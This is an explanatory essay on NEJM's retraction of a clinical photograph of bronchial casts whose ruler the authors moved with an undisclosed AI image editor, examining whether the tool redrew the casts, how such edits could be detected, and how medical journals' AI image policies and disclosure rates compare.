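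If doctors behave like those cell biologists, an undeclared edit usually reflects vanity or ignorance, and the result behind it is usually real. That is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because Rossner was describing a period when a convincing forgery took more skill than it does with a generative image editor. A reader in 2026 has more reason to wonder what else an editing tool might have changed.

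Readers also could not properly measure the casts against the ruler in the picture, because its numbers ran out of order. A lung specialist could still make a rough guess, since the casts had filled the main airways and specialists know how wide those are, but the ruler was there so that readers would not have to guess. Disclosing the edit would not have fixed this problem, but using the original photograph would have, if the ruler in it was legible.

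This puts the editors in some difficulty. If they retracted the item because the hidden edit had made it unreliable, they need to explain why the original images did not restore their confidence. If they wanted to show other authors that the rules matter, then the retraction was partly a punishment, which goes against COPE's guidelines. COPE's new ground for retraction has the same tension, because an editor who applied it literally could retract a paper with sound findings.

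A better defence is that the photograph itself is the finding. Doctors who publish a clinical image claim that it shows what was in front of the camera. Wang and Mu made that claim, and it was not quite true of their picture. The difference may have been slight, but the claim was the main reason for publishing the item, so a journal can reasonably refuse to keep such a picture under its name.

The undisclosed change seems a sufficient reason to withdraw the altered photograph. It is a weaker reason to withdraw the text, in which the authors have admitted no error, and it does not rule out a replacement.

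### The authors' request to retract

The authors asked for the retraction, which makes it look like an agreed outcome and relieves the editors of some of the burden of defending it. Under COPE's guidelines, however, the editor makes the final decision, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Authors cannot force a journal to retract a sound article or prevent it from retracting an unsound one, and COPE says a retraction should not be delayed because authors are uncooperative.

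A request can still be useful evidence. Authors usually know their data better than any editor does, so an editor should take it very seriously when they report that a result is wrong. Casey and Elser did this with their dementia study, but Wang and Mu did not, and they apparently still believed the report they were asking the journal to withdraw. In the PubPeer reply that Retraction Watch quoted, Mu wrote that the clinical conclusions "remain fully valid and intact", and in the notice the authors gave only the policy breach and the AI edit as reasons for retracting.

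Their request therefore adds little to the case for retraction, and even less if the journal suggested it. The editors' reasons are the ones that matter. Chescheir complained to Retraction Watch about notices that give little information beyond the fact of retraction, and argued that readers need to know what the problem was. NEJM's notice is better because it describes what the authors did to the ruler, but it doesn't include the editors' assessment of the original images.

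## Whether the AI tool changed only the ruler

Wang and Mu say they moved the ruler and left the rest of the photograph alone. They could believe this and still be wrong, because many AI image editors redraw the whole picture when the user asks for one small change. The published photograph gives some clues about what happened to the ruler but few about the casts.

### What the doubters saw

The PubPeer commenter read the numbers on the tape between 30 and 40 as "1, 3, ?, 4, ?, ?, ?, ?, 9", according to Retraction Watch. The question marks presumably stand for digits the commenter could not read. If the nine entries correspond to the nine centimetre marks between 30 and 40, the 1, 4 and 9 are in the right place, and the only legible mistake is a 3 where the 2 should be.

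This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone could mistake a blurred 2 for a 3 in a small picture. But the authors have not disputed the reading, and they agree that the numbers are out of order. The tape's odd starting point matters less, because a doctor in a hurry can lay any part of a long tape beside a specimen.

Tangermann reported that some social media users also had doubts about the casts, because they thought the photograph showed too many segments of the man's lungs. A segment is a section of lung with its own branch of the airway. The right lung normally has ten, and the left has eight to ten, depending on how anatomists count them.

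Tangermann did not name these users or give their branch count, and a count alone would be hard to interpret. Each segment's airway divides into smaller branches, so a cast that reaches deep enough will have more than ten tips. The doctors also removed several casts, and the material they saw extended into both lungs. An extra branch would be suspicious only if a lung specialist could identify the others and show that it did not belong anywhere.

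A commenter on Retraction Watch's report thought the casts looked "a little too robust" and too even in colour, and doubted that doctors could easily remove casts from a living patient with so much of the branching intact. The commenter could not read the paywalled paper and did not know whether the patient was alive.

An even black is not very surprising, because the material is full of soot and cameras often lose detail in very dark objects. Other commenters pointed out that some phones automatically alter pictures before saving them, which might also even out the colour. The doubt about the branching is harder to answer.

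### Casts that came out whole

NEJM had published a report of an intact cast before. In November 2018, Gavitt Woodard and Georg Wieselthaler, of the University of California, San Francisco, described a 36-year-old man who had coughed up a complete cast of his right bronchial tree. He had severe heart failure, with a pump supporting his heart, and was receiving heparin to prevent clotting. He had coughed up small amounts of blood before the cast, and he died a week later. Improbable Research's *Breathing* reprinted the report.

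Jon (2018), a member of a home-made tools forum, quoted the journal's legend for that picture as identifying three branches in the upper part of the lung, two in the middle and five in the lower part. A cast from a living patient can therefore keep the branches of all ten segments.

The 2018 cast differed from the Beijing ones, however. It consisted of clotted blood, according to IFLScience's *Somebody Literally Coughed Up a Lung* (2018), and the patient coughed it up himself, whereas the Beijing casts were sooty plugs that doctors had to pull out. ScienceAlert's *A Man Coughed Up This Perfect Blood Clot* explained that such casts are not uncommon, but that this one was enormous and came out in one piece. Wieselthaler called it "very, very, very rare". The 2018 case shows that an intact cast is possible, but not that one is likely.

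A case with a more similar cause gives the doubters some support. *An atypical airway cast* (Ng and Wong, 2023) describes a 60-year-old man in Hong Kong whose airways became blocked two days after he was rescued from a fire. Doctors repeatedly failed to clear the blockage at the bedside. Surgeons eventually removed it with forceps in an operating theatre while a machine supplied oxygen to his blood.

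But that blockage was dead lining that had peeled off the airway wall, and the Hong Kong doctors used forceps. The Beijing doctors used a cryoprobe, which is well suited to mucus plugs and blood clots, according to *Bronchoscopic management of airway foreign bodies in adults*. In *Transbronchoscopic cryotherapy for a giant sputum plug straddling the tracheal carina*, other doctors reported using the same method on a giant plug of sputum where the windpipe divides.

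*Plastic Bronchitis in Children* reviews 55 cases. Most of the casts were relatively hard, and doctors needed forceps in about a third of the children. A firm cast is harder to suck out but probably more likely to keep its branches once a doctor grips it.

The branching in the Beijing photograph is therefore unusual but believable. None of the anatomical doubts is good evidence that software altered the casts. The numbers on the tape are better evidence of what the software did.

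### Why a moved ruler keeps its numbers in order

Sliding or rotating a ruler within a picture changes neither the order of its marks nor the distances between them. Enlarging the ruler increases all the distances by the same factor. Even a perspective correction, which stretches one end more than the other, leaves 32 between 31 and 33.

Mu's explanation that the position adjustment alone disordered the numbers cannot be right if the software only moved the ruler. Either the software drew new digits, or somebody cut the tape into pieces and rearranged them. Nobody would cut up the tape to straighten it, so the software probably redrew at least part of it.

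The authors, who have seen the original photograph, blamed their adjustment rather than blur. That counts against the possibility that the tape was already out of focus, stayed blurred when it was moved, and led the commenter to misread a correct 2. Blur may still have contributed, because an AI editor that redraws an unreadable digit has to put something in its place, and may produce the wrong digit or a shape that is not a digit.

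The authors told Tangermann that the ruler "was not AI-generated". The tape that lay beside the casts in the hospital may well have been real, but AI probably generated some of the digits in the published picture.

### Three ways to make the edit

The oldest method is to cut and paste. The user selects the ruler, drags it to its new position, and fills the gap with background copied from nearby or generated by AI. The digits stay unchanged because the software copies the ruler's pixels. The casts also stay unchanged unless the gap or the ruler's new position overlaps them.

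Another method redraws only a selected region. The user marks an area, called a mask, and the software generates new pixels inside it while keeping the original ones outside. To move a ruler this way, the user would have to include both its old and new positions in the mask. The software could garble the ruler's digits, but it would not change any part of the casts outside the mask.

The last method is to regenerate the whole picture. The user uploads a photograph and types an instruction such as "move the ruler to the top". The software then works in three steps:

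1. It encodes the photograph, which means compressing it into a much smaller set of numbers that describe its content approximately.
2. It generates a new set of numbers, guided by the encoded photograph and the instruction. Many editors start from random noise and remove it gradually until a picture emerges.
3. It decodes the new numbers into pixels.

In this process, the software redraws the casts as well as the ruler, without copying any pixels from the original. The casts may still look almost the same.

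| Method | Digits on the tape | Casts | Fits the disordered numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste, with the gap filled | Stay in order | Unchanged unless the gap or the ruler overlaps them | Only if the digits were already unreadable |
| Redraw a selected region | May come out wrong | Unchanged outside the region | Yes |
| Regenerate the whole picture | May come out wrong | Redrawn, perhaps with small differences | Yes |

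The numbers on the tape make simple cut and paste unlikely, but the published picture cannot show whether the software redrew only a selected region or the whole image. Either method can produce a faulty tape above convincing casts. So can tools that combine the two by regenerating the whole picture and then pasting the original back everywhere except in the selected region.

A seam around the ruler in the Beijing photograph would weakly suggest that the software redrew that region and kept the rest. According to *ExpressEdit* (2026), which describes a tool for editing cartoon faces, Photoshop's version of the Nano Banana Pro editor left visible flaws around the region a user had selected. The absence of a seam would show very little, since a careful user can blend the edges.

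Wang and Mu may not have known which method their tool used. Users can be wrong about this even when they mark the region to edit themselves. In *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a warning from the company's guide to an earlier model that it used a mask only as guidance. The user explained that the model regenerated the whole picture, redrawing the unmarked area as closely as it could. Someone using such a tool could mark only the ruler, look at the result and honestly but mistakenly report that nothing else had changed.

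### How much changes outside the requested edit

If the authors met NEJM's deadline of 5 January 2026, they used a tool available by then. Tests of late-2025 AI image editors are therefore the most relevant to their photograph, while tests of newer ones show whether the problem has persisted.

In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) gave five AI image editors 200 images containing Chinese text, such as shop signs, receipts and screenshots. They asked each editor to replace the text inside a marked box, then measured the share of pixels that changed outside it. This ranged from 3.49% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen editor to 11.46% for Google's Nano Banana. In one picture, Nano Banana changed the name on a noodle shop's sign as requested, but also changed the shop's name on a distant menu, which it had not been asked to do.

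In a picture of one million pixels, 3.49% is about 35,000 pixels, enough to alter several small branches of a cast if the changes fell there. Li and Chu also found that unwanted changes became sparser with distance from the edit. This suggests that casts near the ruler were at greater risk than those farther away, although changes to signs and menus may not be a good guide to changes in mucus.

Li and Ye (2026), in *Edit Fidelity Field*, found a much higher figure for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, apparently the same Qwen model. They used 50 scenes with several pieces of text in each and asked the model to change one of them. It altered 94% of the pieces it should have left alone, and 88% in the 20 outdoor photographs. When asked to change "Exit" to "Entrance" on a motorway sign, it erased a smaller sign nearby.

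The difference between 3.49% and 94% comes largely from what the researchers counted. Li and Chu counted only individual pixels that changed by more than 15 steps on a 255-step scale from black to white. Li and Ye counted a whole piece of text as altered if text-recognition software read it differently or if its pixels changed by more than a small average amount, so a sign that looks fine to a person could still count as altered.

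They expressed that amount as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common measure of how closely two pictures match. It is calculated as

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / E),

where E is the typical difference between matching pixels, on the scale from 0 to 255. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a closer match. Li and Ye set their limit at 35 dB, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 4.5 steps. The pieces of text in their test averaged 22.4 dB, or roughly 19 steps, so many of the changes were probably well over the limit.

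In the largest of these tests, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026, *ConserveEdit*) used Qwen-Image-Edit to make 1,053 edits to everyday photographs, then compared the area outside each requested change with the original. Pixel values there typically differed by about 63 on a 0–255 scale (12.1 dB). When they ran 160 of the edits at twice the width and height, the difference fell to about 20 (22.3 dB).

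Those figures sound worse than the pictures would look. PSNR compares pixels at the same position in each image, so an editor that slightly shifts or enlarges a scene scores very poorly even if every object is still recognisable. The test shows that the editor redrew the surroundings, but not that it added or removed anything important. But even a slight enlargement could matter in a photograph with a ruler.

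Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix this by pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside the marked region, and that area then matched the original exactly. The remaining risk was a badly drawn region. When software automatically chose a region near a face or text that was supposed to stay the same, 48% of the edits still changed that face or text. If Wang and Mu used this kind of tool, a region that overlapped the tip of a cast could have caused similar damage.

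Repeated attempts make unintended changes worse. When Jiang and colleagues fed each edited picture back into the editor, the match outside the edited region fell from 12.1 to 9.9 dB. It is tempting to try again when an AI editor doesn't put an object in exactly the right place. The NEJM authors have not said how many attempts they made.

### Newer editors

Later models still change parts of an image they were not asked to change. In *SatEdit* (July 2026), Talha and Amer gave three AI image editors a satellite image, a mask and an instruction to add or remove something inside the mask. Outside the mask, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 14.3 dB, Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 15.6 dB and a late-2025 version of Qwen scored 14.0 dB. In one example, GPT Image 2 added houses outside the mask.

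Talha and Amer used only 20 images, and satellite pictures are full of fine detail that is hard to reproduce. The results also varied with the task, and Nano Banana 2 reached 22.1 dB when it only had to remove an object. Still, the test is consistent with the warning on OpenAI's forum, because the AI editors changed things outside the mask they were given.

Nano Banana 2 can also give different results from the same picture. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) tested it on 35 damaged or degraded images with 12 different instructions. Repeated runs on the same image produced changes in colour, scale and structure. Some serious errors, such as added objects or distorted shapes, occurred even when the instructions said to stay faithful to the original. Restoring a poor picture involves more guesswork than moving a ruler, but doubters suspect the same kinds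 of changes in the Beijing photograph.

OpenAI has released newer editors since then. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that the company launched that version on 8 September and described it as better at preserving the subjects of users' photographs. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends the Sunburst version of the model for work in which precise editing matters most. The company has since released GPT-Image-2.6. Independent measurements of what these newest models change outside an edit are hard to find. The models came out months after the Beijing photograph, so even if they changed nothing outside an edit, that would not show what an older tool had done to the photograph.

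### Why small digits come out wrong

An AI image editor can damage small digits before it makes any requested change. It discards fine detail when it encodes a photograph, and a digit a few pixels wide has little detail to begin with. Researchers test this step separately by encoding and decoding a picture without editing it. *TokBench* (2025) presents a test of this kind for text and faces, with an emphasis on small ones.

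The damage depends heavily on the encoder. In *VTBench* (2025), the encoders of two well-known image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, produced pictures that closely resembled the originals. Another type of encoder describes a picture with a limited set of codes, and many of these blurred lines, broke up shapes and let colours bleed. *InsightTok* (2026) describes an encoder of this second type that preserved text better than its nearest rival, with software correctly reading 28.89 percentage points more of it. Because encoders differ so much, readers can infer little from the state of the Beijing tape about what else went wrong without knowing which tool the authors used.

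Generating text adds further errors. *TextEditBench* (2025) included tasks that required moving text from one place to another, which is close to what Wang and Mu wanted. It reported that current models often misspelled words or invented meaningless characters. According to *WeEdit* (2026), garbled text mainly affected freely available models. Commercial models such as GPT-Image-1.5 produced clearer text but often altered parts of the picture outside the requested edit.

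That last finding bears on the argument that the tool must have been crude because it got the ruler's numbers wrong. Tangermann called the jumbled sequence "a classic hallmark" of an unsophisticated AI image generator. That may be true, but a better tool could have drawn the digits correctly and still redrawn the casts, so the quality of the ruler is poor evidence of whether the rest of the picture was altered.

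Even specialised software still has difficulty with digits. In November 2026, *EditText* tested an editor built to change text, including small numerals, while preserving everything around it. Text-recognition software found the requested text in the right place in 70.93% of cases, and human judges passed 76.68% of the edits. The area outside the edit scored 0.9769 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* still advises users to compare quality settings if small text is hard to read.

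### Tests on medical images

Researchers have tested AI editors on medical images, but mostly to answer other questions. *MedEBench* (2025) tested seven editors on 1,182 pairs of real clinical images taken before and after treatment, covering 13 parts of the body and 70 editing tasks. When asked to make the described change, the editors showed weaknesses in understanding medical terms and in locating the right part of the picture. An editor with those weaknesses may well alter tissue it should have left alone.

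Later projects have treated unintended changes as a problem in themselves. The scoring guide in *MieDB-100k* (2026) gives a separate score for changes outside the lesion being edited. An image gets four points out of five if these changes are small and have no clinical meaning, and one point if they seriously distort the anatomy. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) warns that unintended changes distort the original clinical presentation, and proposes an editor that works only within a chosen region.

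AI tools can also add false signs of disease to a picture while cleaning it up. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* gives an example of software that created false lesions in a PET scan when it was meant to reduce noise. PET data are very noisy, so the software has to fill in far more than it would with a sharp photograph. It should invent less in an ordinary picture of black casts, except perhaps at the thin ends of the branches.

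None of these projects appears to have asked an AI image editor to move a ruler photographed beside a specimen. A researcher could test this quite easily by photographing casts or similar objects beside a tape, asking several editors from late 2025 to move the tape to the top, and comparing the results with the originals. The test would show how often the editors get the tape's numbers wrong and whether the objects also change when that happens. It could not show what happened in Beijing, because the authors have not said which tool they used.

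The experiments suggest that the software quite possibly redrew the casts, but they give less reason to think it changed them in a way that would mislead a doctor. Large, dark shapes are much easier to reproduce than tiny digits, and many of the measured changes are shifts in position, brightness or texture. Any damage to the casts was most plausibly small, such as an altered tip, an extra twig or a more even colour, but the doubters questioned those same features.

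### How a redrawn ruler changes a measurement

Wrong numbers on a ruler are a different error from wrong spacing. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 cm of tape spans 1,000 pixels in the original photograph and that a cast is 450 pixels long. Each millimetre covers 10 pixels, so the cast measures 45 mm.

If the edit stretched the tape so that 10 cm spanned 1,100 pixels, each millimetre would cover 11 pixels. The same cast would now read as 450 / 11, or about 41 mm, although no one had touched it. If the edit shrank the tape to 900 pixels, the cast would read as 50 mm. The error depends only on how much the tape grew or shrank relative to the cast:

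apparent length = true length × (original tape length / edited tape length).

The numbers could all be perfect in either case, and readers would have no reason to suspect a problem. An AI editor might also space the marks unevenly, which would make the cast seem longer or shorter depending on which stretch of tape the reader used.

Wrong numbers are easier to deal with if the marks are still in the right places, because a reader can ignore the numbers and count the centimetre marks. A reader who relies on the numbers could still get the wrong length. If the PubPeer commenter read the ruler correctly, the misplaced 3 and the 9 are seven marks apart, but subtracting the numbers gives 6 cm.

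Mu's claim that "the scales of the ruler itself are accurate" is about spacing, while the PubPeer commenter complained about numbering, so Mu could be right even though the numbers are wrong. But if the software redrew the tape, nothing built into it would have kept the marks exactly one centimetre apart, and it may have got a distance wrong as well as a digit. The authors have published no measurements to support the claim.

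Moving the ruler could also matter, even if its length in the picture stayed the same. Guidance on forensic photography in *General data protection regulation* recommends placing a ruler near the point of interest without covering it and holding the camera at a right angle to the subject. If the camera was tilted, a centimetre at the top of the picture would cover a different number of pixels than a centimetre beside the casts.

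An error like the one in the example would matter mainly to someone comparing the size of casts across cases.

### How to settle the question

The decisive test is to compare the original file with the published picture, pixel by pixel. A technician would first align the two using several points on the casts and the background, but not on the ruler, to correct for differences in cropping, rotation and size. Software can then subtract one picture from the other, leaving only the differences.

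Li and Chu's method would work with small changes. They convert both pictures to grey and blur them slightly so that image compression does not show up as editing. They then mark every pixel that differs by more than 15 steps out of 255, ignoring the area meant to be edited and discarding isolated patches of fewer than 100 pixels. For the Beijing photograph, the technician would ignore both the ruler's original position and its new one.

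If almost no differences remained, the authors would be right that only the ruler had changed. Differences scattered over the casts and the background would suggest that the software had regenerated the whole picture. Differences only along the edges of the casts nearest the ruler would suggest a badly drawn region. The technician should also repeat the test without the blur, because blurring could hide a change to a thin branch.

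Journals resize and compress pictures before publishing them, and may adjust the colour. NEJM could exclude these changes by comparing the original with the file the authors submitted, which would show what the authors' software had done. An outsider with only the original and the published picture would have to guess which changes the journal had made.

The submitted file's dimensions might help too. Some AI editors produce pictures only in certain sizes. According to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, for example, that model's pictures can be at most 3,840 pixels along either edge, and both dimensions must be multiples of 16. Many phones take photographs 4,032 pixels wide, so the model could not return one at full size. If the submitted file had an AI tool's standard dimensions rather than the camera's, that would hint that the tool had regenerated the whole picture.

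A similarity score alone would not be enough to show that only the ruler changed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, explains that an image can score badly on measures such as PSNR and still be good for diagnosis if the key finding is clear. Conversely, the Beijing photograph could score well even if the tool had added a branch to the casts, because one extra branch would barely change the score. A lung specialist should therefore look at the map of differences and decide whether any of them changes what the casts seem to show.

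The comparison would not reveal any smoothing of the colours that a phone had applied before saving the photograph, because the original file would contain it too. Even a perfect match would not prove that the casts came from the 87-year-old patient, which would have to be checked against his medical records.

Nobody has reported making this comparison. NEJM's editors have not said whether they did, and outsiders have only the edited version to examine.

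## Whether AI edits to clinical photographs should be disclosed or banned

If Wang and Mu's tool redrew the casts along with the ruler, they could have declared the edit honestly and still described it wrongly. Journals can let authors edit clinical photographs with AI if they disclose the edits and take responsibility for the result. Or they can forbid such edits, on the grounds that readers cannot learn from a disclosure what the software changed. Large medical publishers are split between these policies. Monnerat ended the post about the NEJM retraction by asking which AI uses journals should "allow, require disclosure for, or forbid entirely".

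### Allowing edits that authors disclose

The medical publisher BMJ favours disclosure. In *AI use*, its policy for authors, BMJ says it will consider content made with AI and calls its approach "one of transparency". The policy explicitly covers photographs. Authors must name the technology, explain why they used it and describe what it did. BMJ also suggests that they supply a summary of what they put in, what came out and how they checked it.

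Disclosing the use of AI doesn't guarantee acceptance at BMJ. Its editors decide whether the use was suitable, and they may reject an item or change it after publication if the disclosure was inadequate or the use itself was a problem. An editor could therefore accept a photograph in which AI had straightened a ruler but refuse one in which it had erased a scar.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations set common rules for medical journals, takes a similar position. ICMJE (2026) announced in January that it had added a section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* argues that people must check AI-produced material and take responsibility for it, because it can sound authoritative but be wrong. They should also disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

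According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the submitted work. The committee lists "image creators" among the tools covered, a phrase Tangermann also quoted from NEJM's policy, so NEJM probably took its disclosure rule from the committee. Authors who fail to disclose may face "corrective action", and in some circumstances editors may treat the failure as misconduct. That wording would have allowed NEJM either to correct or to retract the Beijing item.

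The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has no specific rule on editing photographs with AI. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, it asks for high-resolution files of clinical images and for before-and-after pictures taken in the same light. It also notes that editors may require the original photographs of blots, laboratory images that show proteins as bands, because many articles use them as primary evidence. The photograph of the casts was also primary evidence, so the same reasoning would apply to it.

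One argument for disclosure is that it reminds authors of their responsibility. Roy Perlis, the editor of JAMA+ AI, said that authors who disclose AI use "at least momentarily consider" that they are responsible for the whole article. His remark appears in *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), the blog Awesome Capital's repost of a MedPage Today report. Disclosure also lets editors judge each edit on its merits, which a flat ban does not.

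In its brand guidelines, BMJ Group says that it chooses not to use "AI-generated or augmented imagery" in any of its communications. Marketing and scientific images serve different purposes, but it is a little odd that BMJ's rule for marketing images is stricter than its rule for clinical photographs.

### Forbidding edits even if authors disclose them

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use AI to help draw a flow chart or a timeline if they disclose it, but bans using AI to create or alter what Elsevier calls primary research images, which include microscope pictures, radiology scans and patient images. Authors may adjust the brightness, contrast and colour balance of these images only with "established image processing software", not with AI.

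Elsevier's policy seems to forbid using AI to alter genuine photographs. Its ban on AI brightness changes would make little sense otherwise, and elsewhere on the page it lists using AI to "generate or alter" patient images as inappropriate. But the main sentence is clumsily worded. It forbids AI changes to images of data "that were not directly obtained in the research", which could be read as exempting a genuine photograph that somebody later altered.

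The brightness rule looks fussy, but there is a decent technical case for it. An ordinary brightness control applies one formula to every pixel, such as

new value = a × old value + b,

where a sets the contrast and b the brightness. Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the change, apart from rounding errors and any pixels that have reached pure black or pure white. A generative image editor that someone asks to brighten a picture may redraw it instead, and no formula will undo that. Elsevier does not give this reason, but it would explain why the publisher cares which software does the job.

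The rule is hard to apply because established software now includes generative tools. Photoshop users, for example, can run Nano Banana Pro inside the program, so authors who have used only Photoshop may believe they have complied.

The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, adopted a similar ban in *Updated Guidance for Author Use of AI in Medical Publication*. Flanagin and colleagues published the guidance on 10 August 2026, according to *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), a summary by Editage, a company that sells editing services to researchers. The guidance prohibits clinical images, illustrations, video and audio that authors have created or manipulated with AI, even if they disclose it. Editage reports that the network had previously discouraged some of the uses it now forbids, or been unclear about them.

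There are exceptions. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary on a website for rheumatologists, lists three:

- AI work on images that is part of a formally disclosed research method
- brightness or contrast changes applied evenly to the whole image
- replacement of the background with a solid colour

For the last two, authors must disclose the software and its version and keep the unedited original for review, though Editage says they must provide the original. Neither summary makes clear whether authors may make the permitted adjustments with AI tools or only with conventional software.

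The guidance came out a little over three months after NEJM's retraction, but neither summary mentions that case. Editage says the editors acted because they saw more invented references and more AI-assisted opinion pieces by people without expertise, while few authors disclosed AI use. None of those reasons concerns photographs, so the timing isn't evidence that the Beijing case prompted the change.

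NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from a standards organisation, quotes the editors as saying that authors must answer for the accuracy of everything they submit, with or without AI. Supporters of a ban accept this principle but question whether taking responsibility is enough. In *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing*, Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues (2026) thought that acknowledging AI use was not enough because it leaves deeper concerns about scientific integrity unresolved. They edit a psychiatry journal and were writing about manuscripts in general, but the point applies with more force to photographs.

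Authors can disclose only the changes they know about, and one who uses an AI image editor to move a ruler may not know that it also redrew the casts. Changes to text are easier to catch, because an author who uses a chatbot to polish a paragraph can read the result and see whether the meaning has changed.

A supporter of disclosure could reply that the editor should ask for the original and compare the two pictures. That would work, but an editor who has a good original can simply publish it. The AI edit then adds only neatness, which is a poor reason to take even a small risk with a clinical photograph. Honest authors would therefore lose very little if journals banned such edits.

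### How the policies treat the ruler

The table shows how each policy, as it stood in late 2026, applies to what Wang and Mu admitted. The JAMA Network entry is based on the two summaries.

| Policy | Moving the ruler with AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Allowed if disclosed | No specific rule on editing photographs; authors must describe the AI use in the cover letter and the submitted work |
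| BMJ | Allowed if disclosed | Authors must name the tool and explain its use, and an editor must find the use suitable |
| Elsevier | Forbidden | A patient image is a primary research image |
| JAMA Network | Forbidden | The edit changed one part of the picture and fits none of the exceptions |

None of the four policies would have allowed the authors to make the edit without disclosing it, so even the lenient ones would have given the editors a reason to act.

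If the authors had moved the ruler by hand in ordinary software, the answers would be less clear, because these rules are mainly about AI. Elsevier refers authors to separate instructions for ordinary image processing. Rossner and Yamada's older rule against moving any feature would cover the edit whether it was made by hand or with AI.

Other journals are just as divided. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 96 required authors to disclose AI use. Thirty-seven allowed AI image generation, 39 did not, and 24 did not specify. Endocrinology journals were more permissive. In *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, 50 of the 84 journals with AI rules allowed AI image generation and five prohibited it.

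Both surveys were about generating images, which is not quite the same as editing a photograph. A journal could allow AI diagrams and still forbid AI changes to a picture of a patient, as Elsevier does. Still, the surveys show that a doctor cannot safely assume one journal's rule applies at another. The rules also keep changing. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) described another revision on 2 December.

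### How often authors disclose AI use

A disclosure policy works only if authors comply. The JAMA Network has required disclosure since August 2023, and BMJ made its questions about AI mandatory in April 2024; both have since counted authors' responses.

Awesome Capital reported that authors disclosed AI use in about 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between 29 August 2023 and 31 October 2025. The rate rose from 1.71% at the start to 5.97% at the end. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues had earlier counted 2,257 disclosures in 82,829 manuscripts, or 2.7%, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, which covered submissions up to May 2025. The later rate is higher at least partly because it includes more recent months, when disclosure was more common.

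*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 journals between 8 April and 6 November 2024. AI use was disclosed for 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. BMJ's average for that period was already close to the rate the JAMA Network reached only in late 2025.

This gap may exist because the two publishers worded their questions differently or because their authors behave differently. The mix of articles does not explain it. The JAMA Network count included opinion pieces and letters, which carried AI disclosures more often than original research did, so its rate would have been even lower without them.

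Both rates are far below those in surveys, where 28% to 76% of researchers say they have used AI in their research. The comparison is rough because the surveys count people who have ever used AI, while the journals count individual manuscripts. A researcher who used AI for one paper in five would count as a user in the survey but would need to disclose it in only one of five submissions. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported".

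Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026) noted in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* that researchers had detected AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic publications, but that very few authors disclosed it. Detectors make mistakes, and some of that text may have come from grammar tools that journals do not require authors to declare.

Very few of the BMJ disclosures concerned images. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, a conference abstract by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports 36 that mentioned image processing. The preprint of the same title reports 49 for "image processing or analysis". That is between one submission in 700 and one in 500, and some of these disclosures were probably about using AI to measure something in an image rather than to change how it looked.

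No one can tell from these figures how many clinical photographs authors have altered with AI. Neither study separated photographs from other images, and the BMJ study covered research papers rather than single clinical pictures. Self-reports also cannot distinguish authors who did not use AI from those who used it without disclosing it. A count like BMJ's would have included the Beijing manuscript among the many that reported no AI use.

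Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, an opinion paper about text, suggested that some authors may not disclose AI use because they expect a lower score if they do. In the JAMA Network data, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before review. This does not show that editors penalised disclosure, since weaker manuscripts may have involved more AI.

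Others may not know what to disclose because the criteria are unclear, as Matsubara also pointed out. For photographs, a better question than "Did you use AI?" would be "Has anyone moved, removed or redrawn anything in this picture since the camera saved it?" It would also cover edits made by hand and be harder to answer wrongly by accident.

In the BMJ study, 31.4% of authors who disclosed AI use did not name the specific tool, although the policy calls for it. The name matters for photographs because AI image editors differ widely in what they change outside the requested edit.

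Too few authors disclose AI use, which is a serious problem for a disclosure rule, but a ban does not solve it. Authors who overlook a question about AI may well overlook a ban too, and Wang and Mu say they did not know about the journal's policy. In practice, a ban helps authors who do read the rules, because they know to send the original and don't have to guess whether an edit is acceptable.

### Phone cameras and noise reduction

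Before saving a picture, a phone may combine several exposures, remove noise and sharpen edges, sometimes with machine learning. The doctor who took the picture has not edited it and may not know that the phone altered it.

Both disclosure rules and bans cause problems if editors apply them literally to phone photographs, a large share of which involve machine learning. BMJ's definition of AI includes any technology that uses machine learning, so authors would have to declare these photographs, and editors would learn little from such a common declaration. Under Elsevier's ban, the same photographs might be unpublishable. Elsevier exempts AI that researchers use to collect data if they describe it in their methods section, but a single clinical picture with a short legend has no methods section.

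The simplest solution is to define an edit as any change made after the camera saves the file. The JAMA Network's requirement to keep the unedited original seems to be based on roughly this definition. Some distortion will still get through, since the original file includes any changes the phone made. Doctors can reduce this risk by switching off optional enhancements or, on phones that allow it, also saving a less processed raw file.

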